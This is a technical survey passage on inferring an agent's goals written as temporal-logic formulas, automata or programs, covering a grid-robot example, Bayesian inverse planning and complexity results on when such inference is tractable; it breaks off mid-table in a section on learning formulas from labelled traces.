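# Inferring goals written as temporal-logic formulas or programs: where it is tractable and which constraints make it so

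## Inferring a goal that is a formula, an automaton or a program

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Most programs for it start from a short list of possible goals, such as the places a person might be walking to, and find the one that best fits the observed steps. Many ordinary goals do not fit on such a list. For example, "lock the door after everyone has left" specifies an order of events, and an observer needs a language to express goals like that. Researchers have mostly used temporal logic, finite automata and program code. Each of these can express infinitely many goals, which makes inference harder.

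### A robot on coloured tiles

A robot moves on an 8-by-8 grid. Most squares are plain, but yellow squares are charging points, red squares are lava, blue squares are water and brown squares are places to dry off. At each step the robot tries to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 1/32 wind pushes it down regardless. The task has three clauses: reach yellow, never touch red, and, after touching blue, touch brown before touching yellow. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses the last clause as an example of a task that depends on history. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a puzzle for an observer.

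In the puzzle, the observer already knows the clauses about yellow and red and has to infer the one about blue and brown. The robot tries to move left, slips into a blue square, visits a brown one and then heads down, even though a direct route to yellow was open. This detour would be strange if the robot only had to recharge and avoid lava, but it makes sense if the robot had to dry off before recharging. The record ends before the robot reaches yellow, so the observer never sees the task completed.

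A trace is a finite record of what held or what the agent did at each time step. A labelled trace is marked as satisfying the goal or not. A demonstration is an unlabelled trace from an agent that was trying to achieve a goal unknown to the observer, and the attempt may have failed. Failed attempts can still be informative. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give an example in which wind carries a robot off course and it never achieves its goal, but its intended moves still make the goal fairly clear.

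### Why a reward on single squares is not enough

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually expresses a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers. The standard reward function is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything earlier.

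A Markovian reward easily handles yellow and red, with a bonus on yellow and a heavy penalty on red, but it cannot handle the drying clause. From some plain squares, the robot can go to yellow either directly or by way of brown, and it may arrive at such a square dry or wet. The rewards it collects from there depend on the route it takes next and not on how it got there, so the same route gives more reward whether the robot is dry or wet. But a dry robot succeeds by either route, while a wet robot succeeds only by way of brown. If the two routes give the same reward, a wet robot has no reason to dry off, and if the brown route gives more, a dry robot has a reason to go through brown unnecessarily.

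Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that for each kind, there are tasks in some environments that no Markovian reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the robot's position. Another has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, but any reward that makes them both optimal does the same for the two policies that use one action in both states.

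To check whether these cases were contrived, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) lists three papers that give necessary and sufficient conditions for particular types of task.

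The standard repair is for a designer who knows the task to add a flag to the state, here "wet" or "dry", which makes the reward Markovian again. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that an observer trying to discover the task cannot do this, because they do not know which flag to add. Adding the whole history to the state would cover every case, but with four possible moves per step there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves, even without counting the effects of the wind.

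### The same task in three notations

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for properties of sequences. Let a trace have steps 0 to *n*, and at each step let some basic facts hold, such as "yellow" when the robot stands on yellow. Formulas combine these facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and a few operators about time:

| Formula | Holds at step *i* when |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | step *i*+1 exists and φ holds there |
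| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at step *i* or some later step |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at step *i* and every later step |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at step *i* or some later step, and φ holds at every step from *i* until then |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. LTL originally dealt with infinite sequences, and the table gives the version for finite traces, called LTLf. A fragment of the logic is the set of formulas that use only some of the operators, for instance only F and ∧.

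To keep the example small, let every trace end when the robot first stands on yellow. The task is then

F yellow ∧ G ¬red ∧ G (blue → (¬yellow U brown)).

The last part means that whenever the robot is on blue, it stays off yellow until it has been on brown.

A deterministic finite automaton does the same job with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. It has one start state and some accepting states, and it accepts a trace if the last input leaves it in an accepting state. A task automaton is one that accepts exactly the traces that achieve the goal. Four states are enough for the robot:

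| State | blue | brown | yellow | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start) | wet | dry | done | failed |
| wet | wet | dry | failed | failed |
| done (accepting) | done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Plain squares leave the state unchanged. Without the drying clause, the "wet" row disappears and three states are enough. For the observer, finding the missing clause means discovering that the automaton needs the "wet" state as extra memory.

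As code, the task looks like this:

```
def achieved(trace):
    wet = False
    for tile in trace:
        if tile == "red":    return False
        if tile == "blue":   wet = True
        if tile == "brown":  wet = False
        if tile == "yellow": return not wet
    return False
```

The three notations can all express this task, but they differ in what else they can express. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, but an automaton can also check that the robot touched blue an even number of times, which no LTLf formula over these colours can do. A program can also check that the robot touched brown exactly as often as blue, which a finite automaton can't do because it requires a counter with no upper limit.

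An automaton of this sort only accepts or rejects, but many goals can be met to different degrees. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes automata that output rewards instead. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a start state and possibly some terminal states. At each step it moves to a new state based on the events that have just occurred, and gives a reward for that transition. (This is a "simple" reward machine; in the general form, each state supplies a whole reward function.) The table above becomes a reward machine if the move from "dry" to "done" gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0. Any Markovian reward needs only one state. With more states, the reward can depend on history as far as regular expressions can describe it, which rules out counting how many times the agent has visited a place. If the agent tracks the machine's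 state along with its own position, the reward is Markovian again and ordinary learning methods apply.

Somebody also has to supply the labelling function, which turns raw states and actions into events like "blue". Formulas and automata built on it cannot refer to events it omits, which can make goal inference less accurate. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), for example, one model reduces moving objects to predicates such as "touching" and "close" before it infers goals, and it identifies goals less accurately than a model that keeps the physics.

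### From behaviour to a probability for each goal

Notation alone does not pick out a goal. For that, the usual tool is Bayes' rule. For a goal *g* and an observed trace,

P(*g* | trace) ∝ P(*g*) × P(trace | *g*).

The prior P(*g*) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The likelihood P(trace | *g*) is the probability of the observed behaviour if the agent had that goal, and it requires an agent model: an assumed rule that turns a goal and a situation into action probabilities. The usual one, which Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, applied to goal inference, is

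P(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected value, for an agent with goal *g*, of taking action *a* in situation *s*, less the cost of the action. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1. With β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, with β = 1 it picks the better action 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. Mistakes are possible but expensive ones are rare. Inferring goals by running such a model backwards goes by the name of inverse planning.

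When the goal depends on history, *s* has to include the relevant part of that history as well as the robot's position, since a wet robot and a dry one on the same square should act differently. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues give a completed trace the value λ if it achieves the goal and 0 if it does not. They set λ so that the modelled agent succeeds with a chosen probability. Raising λ always raises that probability, so a binary search finds the right value.

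The likelihood of a whole trace is the product, over its steps, of the probability of each action and the probability of its outcome. The wind does not depend on the robot's goal, so its contribution cancels when the observer compares goals, and an unlucky gust does not count against any of them.

Here is one update in full. The observer considers two goals, "reach yellow" with prior 0.8 and "reach yellow and avoid red" with prior 0.2. The robot then makes a detour around a red square. A robot with the simpler goal would do that with probability 0.2, and a robot that avoids red would do it with probability 0.9. The products are

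- reach yellow: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- reach yellow and avoid red: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

and the posterior for the second goal is 0.18 / (0.16 + 0.18) ≈ 0.53. One detour has taken it from an outsider to slight favourite. A second detour with the same probabilities would bring it to about 0.84.

Two parts of this calculation take much more computation on larger problems. To get the figures 0.2 and 0.9 from the agent model, the observer has to solve a planning problem for each goal. The denominator is a sum over the hypothesis class, the set of goals the observer considers. That class has two members here, but there are about 69 billion ways to fill in a four-state table like the robot's, although many of them describe the same task, and a goal can need more than four states.

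The choice of prior matters more in a large class too. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* often treats all candidates as equally likely. This is reasonable for a short list, but equal probabilities over an infinite list could not add up to 1. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues give a goal a lower prior probability the longer its description is. Their best goal has the smallest sum of description length and surprise, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Adding the drying clause therefore improves a goal only if it reduces the surprise of the robot's trip to the brown square by more than the extra automaton state adds to the description length.

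### Where the question comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it was maximising. It originated in control theory in the 1960s and took its present form around 2000. Behaviour alone cannot identify the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and probabilistic agent models were introduced partly to deal with this. Work on formal goals responds to two further problems. A reward learned in one place may encode a different task if the charging point moves or the wind changes. Rewards also do not combine safely, because an agent that maximises the sum of two rewards may sacrifice one for the other. Formulas and automata, by contrast, can be joined with a logical "and". *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a regulator who wants to add "never allow the vehicle to speed when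 children are present" to whatever a system has learned, without retraining it.

The methods for learning automata come from grammatical inference. A typical problem there is to find the smallest automaton that accepts one given set of strings and rejects another. The strings are labelled, and there is no agent. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) treats a demonstration as an unlabelled path biased towards success, so the observer has no labels but can use some knowledge of how agents behave.

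The third source is psychology. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a mouse running through a simple maze to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse always took a more or less direct path. In the other it first ran to an unmarked point in the middle and then to the cheese. After each run, people judged which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting place. In the second condition they first expected the direct route, but grew more confident with each run that the mouse would go through the middle. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern when the prior favours simple goals and evidence for a complicated one accumulates.

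The mouse's complicated goal is already a temporal formula, F (middle ∧ F cheese). The inference was easy because Baker and colleagues allowed only goals with one end point and at most one stop on the way. On an 8-by-8 grid, that would make 64 simple goals and 4,032 complicated ones, few enough to score one at a time. Scoring a given set of candidates is still common. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), for example, does it with goals written in a standard planning language and a temperature parameter that serves the same purpose as β.

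Alignment researchers, who want AI systems to pursue what people actually intend, took up this question because human goals seem to extend over time. *Hierarchical planning*, a forum post from no later than the start of 2021, argues that people do not have preferences over momentary states of the universe, since nobody wants the world frozen in its single best state. According to the post, the obvious alternative, preferences over entire histories, is so general that it is hard to say anything interesting about it. The post argues that people instead break a goal like "doing good" into subtasks, and treat some patterns that stretch over time as if they were single states.

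Tan Zhi Xuan, then a PhD student at MIT, agreed in the comments and described a plan to model people as hierarchical planners and infer their goals and subgoals by Bayesian methods. Another participant asked how practical it would be to move from a few hand-crafted goals to a much larger space of models, and how much more computation that would take. Xuan called these open research questions and wrote that inference is tractable for certain flexible Bayesian models, but not in general. Xuan was optimistic because people from similar cultures seem to share expectations about a vast range of goals and infer one another's goals without much apparent difficulty. Xuan thought the problem would be harder for both humans and machines without shared expectations. Human performance is evidence that such inference is feasible, but it doesn't show what method people use. A separate difficulty raised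 in the thread is that a player who loses a racing game may have wanted to win but driven badly, so an observer has to learn about the player's driving as well as the goal.

### What "tractable" can mean

Strictly speaking, a problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the input. Such results exist for learning automata, but they tend to come with conditions. The classic algorithm L* learns an unknown automaton by asking a polynomial number of questions of the form "does this trace achieve the goal?" and a linear number of the form "is this automaton the right one?". Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues note that in practice there is often nobody who can answer the second kind of question.

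Other problems are hard in general but manageable when a particular quantity is small. If the running time is 2^*k* × *n*, where *n* is the length of the data and *k* the number of states in the automaton, then 1,000 steps of data and 5 states take 32,000 operations, while 40 states take about 10^15. Such a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable because the exponential part of the running time depends only on *k*, and for any fixed *k* the time grows as the same power of *n*. This guarantee is useful mainly if the automata for real goals have few states.

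Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled traces is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Programs that pass the problem to a general-purpose logic solver still often find the answer efficiently. A claim that inference is tractable often means only that a program ran quickly on the examples tried, which does not guarantee that it will be fast on others.

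A guarantee may cover only part of the work. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia report that they reduced the complexity of computing how well a given goal explains the demonstrations from exponential to polynomial in the length of the episode. That result doesn't cover choosing which goals to try. Two years later, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues still described the space of goals to be searched as intractably large and often infinite.

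## Why exact inference is infeasible in general

To find the best goal exactly, an observer has to score every goal in the hypothesis class or have a reason to rule it out. This takes a lot of computation because there are many candidate goals, each comes with its own planning problem, and planning has to keep track of earlier events when a goal depends on the past. These factors multiply, and the total soon becomes unmanageable even for the robot on coloured tiles.

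### The number of candidates

The robot's task automaton has four states and reads four colours, so its transition table has 16 cells. Each cell can hold any of the four states, and each state may or may not be accepting. With a fixed start state, this gives 4^16 × 2^4 automata, the 69 billion mentioned earlier. Some of these have states that no trace can reach, and some describe the same task and differ only in the names of the three states other than the start. Renaming accounts for a factor of at most six, so more than 11 billion automata remain after removing the renamed copies.

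A fifth state raises the count to 5^20 × 2^5, or about 3 × 10^15. Tracking more facts about the world also raises it. The four colours give only four inputs because they exclude one another. When facts can hold at the same time, as when a robot stands on yellow while carrying a parcel with a low battery, each combination is a separate input. Ten such facts give 1,024 inputs, so a table with only four states has 4,096 cells.

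Formulas are about as numerous. The robot's formula has 14 symbols, not counting brackets. The same four colours and seven operators (¬, ∧, →, X, F, G and U) can form about 3.6 trillion formulas of exactly that length, and each additional symbol multiplies the number by about ten.

A prior that favours short descriptions, like the one Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues use, makes the search finite. Once the observer has found a goal whose description length and surprise add up to 40 bits, no goal with a description longer than 40 bits can beat it, because surprise cannot be negative. But there are about two trillion strings of 40 bits or fewer. Labelling the traces would not remove the difficulty, because finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard even with labels.

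### A planning problem for each candidate

Scoring a goal with the agent model requires solving a planning problem. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), which studies goal inference over very large or infinite sets of goals, notes that planning is itself hard.

The simplest standard version, classical planning, leaves out chance. A list of true-or-false facts describes the world. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. PSPACE includes NP, so planning is at least as hard as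 any problem in NP. As Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recall in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

The difficulty is that a short list of facts can describe a world with a very large number of states. Helmert (2009), in *Computational complexity of classical planning*, notes that planning takes time polynomial in the size of the transition system, which consists of the world states and the moves between them. But the transition system can be exponentially larger than the description of the task. An 8-by-8 grid has 64 states, and adding 20 doors that can each be open or shut raises that to about 67 million. Even the shortest plan can have nearly as many steps as there are states. If the actions imitate a 20-digit binary counter, reaching the last state takes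 about a million steps.

The agent model has this problem too, because it needs the action values *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every candidate goal. Suppose that achieving the goal gives a reward of 1 and actions carry no penalty. The best achievable value is then above 0 exactly when some plan achieves the goal, so computing the values exactly also determines whether such a plan exists.

### From a formula to an automaton

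If the candidate is a formula, the usual method first converts it into an automaton. A formula of length *n* becomes a nondeterministic automaton with up to about 2^*n* states, which may have several possible next states for the same input. This is then converted into a deterministic automaton, which has to track every state the first one could be in. A set of 2^*n* states has 2^(2^*n*) subsets, so the growth is doubly exponential. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives the same rates for both kinds of automata, and *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives a doubly exponential bound for LTLf.

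An example shows how a short formula can require so much memory. A robot reads a series of codes, each with *k* binary digits. After a signal, it enters one more code, and the goal is for this last code to repeat an earlier one. A formula can express this by comparing the codes digit by digit, using X to pick out each digit, and its length grows roughly as *k*². A deterministic automaton reads the trace once from left to right, so it reads the earlier codes before the last one, and its state must record which codes have occurred. There are 2^*k* codes and therefore 2^(2^*k*) possible sets of them. With *k* = 5, the automaton needs at least 2^32 states, or about 4.3 billion.

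No better translation can avoid this in general. For LTL over infinite traces, *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) cites a lower bound that is also doubly exponential. These are worst cases, and the robot's own formula, with 14 symbols, needs only four states. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) confirms that translating LTL remains hard in the worst case, but describes a route through finite-trace automata that a program can minimise along the way, which can make translation much faster in practice. An observer who tries every formula up to some length may still have to translate some of the hard ones.

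Converting an automaton to a formula can also make the description much longer. For automata that have an equivalent LTL formula, *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* gives a translation whose output can be triply exponential in the size of the automaton. This is an upper bound, and shorter translations may exist. A goal that is short as an automaton may be very long as a formula, so a prior based on description length can rank the same goals differently in the two notations.

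Given the automaton, the observer plans in the product of the world and the automaton, where each state pairs the robot's position with an automaton state. The robot's task has 64 × 4 = 256 such states. The task with five-digit codes would have at least 275 billion on the same grid.

### Goals that depend on the past

An observer may not have an automaton for each candidate goal. In the most general case, a goal is a set of traces that count as successes, with no indication of which earlier events matter. To be sure of keeping the events that matter, the observer must then add the whole history to the state, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call unrolling.

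The result is a tree. At some nodes the robot chooses a move, at others the wind decides the outcome, and each leaf is one complete trace, with a reward if it achieves the goal. The calculation runs backwards from the leaves. A node where the wind acts gets the average of its branches, weighted by their probabilities. A node where the robot chooses gets

*V* = ln Σ exp(*Q*(*a*)),

where the sum runs over the available moves and *Q*(*a*) is the value of the branch for move *a*. The robot then takes move *a* with probability exp(*Q*(*a*) − *V*). This is the earlier agent model with β absorbed into the size of the reward, except that *V* also allows for the robot's later mistakes.

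The arithmetic at each node is easy, but the tree has too many nodes. Away from the edges of the grid, the wind gives the actions up, left and right two possible outcomes each. Down has one, so each step has seven branches. A tree of 10 steps has 282 million leaves, and a tree of 20 steps has about 8 × 10^16. The tree grows exponentially with the length of the episode, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call the curse of history.

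For its actual task, the robot should behave the same way after any two of these histories that have the same number of steps left and end on the same tile with the automaton in the same state. The automaton therefore replaces 8 × 10^16 histories with 256 states at each of 20 steps. To keep track of the past, the observer needs either an automaton, which may be enormous, or the full histories, whose number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Decision diagrams, described in a later section, can merge equivalent histories without this growth.

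### What the total comes to

With automata as candidates, the total is roughly the number of automata times the work of planning for each one. For the robot's grid, with 20 steps, four moves and at most two outcomes per move, planning takes about 64 × *k* × 4 × 2 × 20 operations for an automaton with *k* states. At a billion operations per second, the totals are:

| States | Automata | Operations for each | Total time |
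|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 million | 30,720 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 69 billion | 40,960 | 33 days |
| 5 | 3 × 10^15 | 51,200 | 5,000 years |
| 6 | 3 × 10^20 | 61,440 | 590 million years |

The drying clause needs a fourth state, which lengthens the search from minutes to a month, even on a small grid where the observer knows exactly how the wind behaves. Removing duplicate automata would shorten the search by a modest factor, but adding one more state would lengthen it by a much larger one. On a map with 67 million positions instead of 64, each candidate would take about a million times as long, and even the three-state search would take about four years.

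The product of world and automaton also slows other kinds of scoring. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe an earlier method that selects the formula an optimal agent would violate least often relative to an agent that acts at random. The method plans on the explicit product for each formula, and they report that it runs slowly even in worlds with two states and two actions.

### If the observer does not know how the world responds

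All these figures assume that the observer knows the wind. An observer who does not know it could try to learn a policy for each candidate goal by reinforcement learning and then compare each policy with the demonstration. The standard guarantee for such learning, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), is that with high probability the learned policy will be close to the best one after a number of steps that the learner can bound in advance from the size of the environment and the accuracy required.

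For most LTL goals, no algorithm can offer this guarantee. The exceptions are the formulas whose truth depends only on some fixed number of initial steps, such as X X yellow, which says that the robot stands on yellow two steps from the start. "Eventually yellow" is not an exception, because yellow may come arbitrarily late on an infinite trace.

A door with two buttons shows why. Each press of one button opens the door with a small probability *q*, and the other button does nothing. If the goal is that the door eventually opens, pressing the right button forever succeeds with certainty and pressing the wrong one always fails. But the learner cannot tell them apart until the door opens, which takes an average of 1/*q* presses of the right button. Since *q* can be arbitrarily small, any number of presses fixed in advance will be too few for some door. A deadline of 20 presses removes the problem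 because, if *q* is tiny, even the right button almost never works in time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success.

Deadlines of this kind are common in goal inference. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider only goals that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "recharge before step 20", so the impossibility result does not apply to them. For goals without a deadline, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* recovers a guarantee by adding the ε-recurrence time, which measures how fast a policy comes to satisfy the goal. The number of samples is then polynomial in this time and the other relevant quantities. For the door, that number would grow as *q* shrinks.

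### Goal inference is hard even when planning is free

People infer one another's goals within seconds, and cognitive scientists have tried to explain how this is possible if the calculation is so large. Their version of the problem starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

*Intentional communication*, a paper on how people infer what others are trying to communicate, describes the network for inverse planning. The network has a state variable and an action variable for every time step, and a set of goal variables that stay the same throughout. The goals affect the states only through the actions. Several goals can be active at once, as when a person tying a shoelace stops to scratch an itchy chin. The observer knows the network and sees all the states and actions. The task is to find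 the most probable combination of goal values given those observations.

Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, analysed the complexity of this task. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarise the results and relate them to the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's hypothesis that imitation, teaching and norms make people more alike, and that this "mindshaping" makes understanding them tractable.

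Exact inference is NP-hard in general because a network can encode problems already known to be hard. But NP-hard problems can still be fixed-parameter tractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) gives the example of finding a short round trip through a set of cities, which stays manageable if most of the cities lie on a circle and only a few lie inside it.

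For goal inference, Blokpoel and colleagues examined five quantities that might be small in everyday life. Zeppi and Blokpoel then asked which cultural process could keep each of them small:

| Quantity | What it measures | What might keep it small |
|---|---|---|
| Observed actions | how many actions the observer sees | ritual, in some situations |
| Goal variables | how many goals the agent may pursue at once | habit and codified culture |
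| Available actions | how many actions the agent can choose from at a step | a limited stock of behaviours handed down |
| Values per goal variable, *g* | how many alternatives there are for each goal | no known process |
| Ambiguity, 1 − *p* | how far the probability *p* of the best explanation falls short of 1 | teaching, norms and imitation |

Two of the four results are negative. The problem remains intractable when there are few observed actions, few available actions and few goal variables. It also remains intractable when there are few observed and available actions and *g* is small. So none of these four restrictions is enough by itself to make the problem tractable, and a short record of an agent with few options can still be hard to interpret.

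The other two results show that the problem is tractable if both the number of goal variables and *g* are small, or if *g* is small and the best explanation is highly probable. Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no result for low ambiguity alone, but they expect that it would not be enough. *Intentional communication* proves that it is not enough for a related task, in which the observer infers only what someone means to communicate while that person also pursues other goals. The task remains hard because each combination of the other goals may change which message is most probable.

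Inference is tractable when there are few goal variables and each has few possible values, because the observer can score every combination. With *K* variables and *g* values each, there are *g*^*K* combinations, so three variables with four values each give 64. If only *K* is limited, the running time is *g*³ for three variables and *g*⁶ for six. The exponent grows with *K*, which fixed-parameter tractability does not allow. If only *g* is limited, say to 2, there are still 2^*K* combinations, more than a million for 20 variables.

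Another count suggests why inference is easier when the best complete explanation has a high probability *p*. Suppose the observer fixes the goal variables one at a time and drops any partial explanation less probable than the best complete one. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/*p* partial explanations survive each round. With *p* = 0.6 only one survives, and with *p* = 0.3 at most three do. Each survivor branches into *g* new ones, so *g* must still be small. The observer must also be able to compute the probability of a partial explanation quickly.

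Every known tractability result thus requires a limit on *g*, the one quantity for which Zeppi and Blokpoel found no cultural explanation. They point out that even if people shared all their possible goals, the set could still be enormous. This weakens Xuan's argument that shared expectations about goals make inference easier, though such expectations might still help by making one explanation much more probable than the rest. Zeppi and Blokpoel also consider a mental process that would pick out the relevant goals before inference begins, but they note that deciding what is relevant is a notoriously hard problem.

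### What this means for formulas and automata

An expressive goal language makes *g* very large. A goal variable has 64 values if it ranges over the squares of the grid, trillions if it ranges over formulas of up to 14 symbols, and infinitely many if it ranges over all formulas. When *g* is this large, neither of the two tractable cases applies.

This is an interpretation, however, because the theorems of Blokpoel and colleagues are about networks that list every value of every variable, with running time measured against the size of that list. A grammar a few lines long can generate trillions of goals. Splitting a four-state automaton into 20 variables, one for each cell of its table and one for each state's accepting status, would keep *g* small, since each variable would have at most four values. But the robot's action would then depend on all 20 variables at once, so an ordinary probability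 table would still need an entry for each of the 69 billion automata.

The network makes the problem look easier than it is for an observer of the robot, because the planning has already been done. Its tables contain the probability of each action in each state for each combination of goals. *Intentional communication* acknowledges a similar simplification in its model, which assumes that the observer knows which goals and actions are relevant and how they depend on one another, although finding this out may itself require a lot of computation. The paper's tractability results also rely on the observer seeing every relevant state and action.

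Intuition can be wrong about which restriction will make inference tractable. Van de Pol and colleagues studied a different problem, reasoning about what others believe, including their beliefs about other people's beliefs. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete in their model but that the depth of nesting is not the source of the difficulty, although many researchers had suspected it was.

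### Approximate inference

Kwisthout and van Rooij argue in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* that approximation can be at most part of the solution to intractability, since most if not all forms of approximate Bayesian inference are also NP-hard when the input is unrestricted. They are responding to defenders of Bayesian models, who often say that people do not compute exact answers but may use rules of thumb, draw a few samples or settle for an explanation that is good enough.

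Part of the disagreement comes from the word "approximate", which can have three meanings. Suppose the best explanation of the robot's behaviour is the full task with the drying clause, which has probability 0.40. An approximation could be a goal that is almost as probable, say 0.38, but requires quite different behaviour. It could be a goal that differs from the best one in a single clause but has a probability of only 0.01. Or it could be the output of a procedure that finds the best goal 95% of the time. Achieving one of these kinds of approximation does not guarantee achieving the others.

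Approximation makes some hard problems easy, but not all of them. For the knapsack problem, which here means choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the best answer as one likes. For the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest group in a network whose members are all connected to one another, no polynomial-time approximation of this kind exists unless P = NP. So approximate inference is not necessarily feasible.

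Kwisthout and van Rooij describe a case where approximation works under certain conditions. An observer wants the explanation that is best in the most possible worlds, which differ in facts the observer did not see, such as whether the robot knew about a shortcut. The method picks a world at random, finds the best explanation there, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If there are two candidates and one is best in 90% of worlds, 15 samples bring the chance of a wrong answer below 1%. If it is best in only 51%, the same standard calculation gives about 23,000 samples. The winner's margin can shrink exponentially with the number of unseen facts, so the number of samples needed can grow exponentially too.

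The method is tractable when the unseen facts rarely change which explanation is best, the network's connections are mostly local (as measured by its treewidth), and each variable has few possible values. The last condition is much like the limit on *g*. Finding the best explanation in one sampled world takes time proportional to *c*^*w* × *n*, where *c* is the largest number of values of any variable, *w* is the treewidth and *n* is the number of variables. At a treewidth of 5, *c*^*w* is 32 with two values per variable and 10^15 with a thousand.

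Kwisthout and van Rooij ask anyone who claims that people reason quickly by approximating to specify the kind of approximation, name the restrictions that make it tractable, prove that they do, and give evidence that they hold where people reason well. Their own evidence on the last point is incomplete. They argue that human knowledge probably has low treewidth, because limiting treewidth prevents overfitting in machine learning and people also seem to avoid overfitting. They cite theoretical work suggesting that unseen facts rarely matter, but they know of no study that confirms this in people.

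## Temporal formulas learned from labelled traces

Suppose someone watches the robot on the coloured tiles and marks each trace as a success or a failure. The observer then doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each candidate goal, and needs no agent model, because it no longer matters how the robot chose its moves. To test a formula, the observer checks that it holds on every successful trace and on no failed one, which takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the data. The observer still has to search through the candidate formulas.

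### The smallest formula that fits

The usual task is to find the smallest formula that fits the labels. In the yes-or-no version, the input is a set of positive traces, a set of negative traces and a number *k*, and the answer is yes if some formula of size at most *k* separates the two sets, meaning that it holds on every positive trace and on no negative one. A formula's size is its number of symbols, not counting brackets, so F(a ∧ Fb) has size 5.

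*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) gives a small example in which each letter stands for what holds at one step. The positive trace is ab and the negative trace is aab. The only formulas of size 1 are the letters a and b, which describe the first step. Both traces start with a, so neither formula separates them. The formula Xb means that the second letter is b, which is true of ab and false of aab, so the smallest separating formula has size 2.

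Without the limit on formula size, the problem would be trivial. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, point out that a formula could list where each positive trace first differs from each negative one. Such a formula would fit the data, but it would be long, hard to read and of little use on new traces. Preferring small formulas serves the same purpose as the prior on short descriptions in the Bayesian calculation.

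### Which operators make it hard

The oldest results are about automata. According to Mascle and colleagues, Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of labelled traces is NP-hard, and Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that even approximating it is hard. If the smallest automaton has *m* states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with at most *mᵏ* states, for any fixed *k*, unless P = NP.

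Formulas have a more rigid structure than automata, so they might be easier to find. To see whether they are, Mascle and colleagues went through every fragment built from X, F, G, ∧ and ∨ ("or"). They left out negation and until, and they assumed that exactly one letter holds at each step, as with the tiles. There are 32 such fragments. For a fixed alphabet, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the fragment contains none of these pairs:

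- X and ∧
- X and ∨
- F and ∧
- G and ∨

Every other fragment is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. This holds even with only two or three letters.

Thirteen fragments avoid all four pairs. They fall into four groups, none of which can express much:

| Operators allowed | What a formula can express |
|---|---|
| any of X, F and G | a certain letter occurs at a given step, at some point from that step on, at every step from then on, or at the last step |
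| ∧ and ∨, or one of them | the first letter belongs to a certain set |
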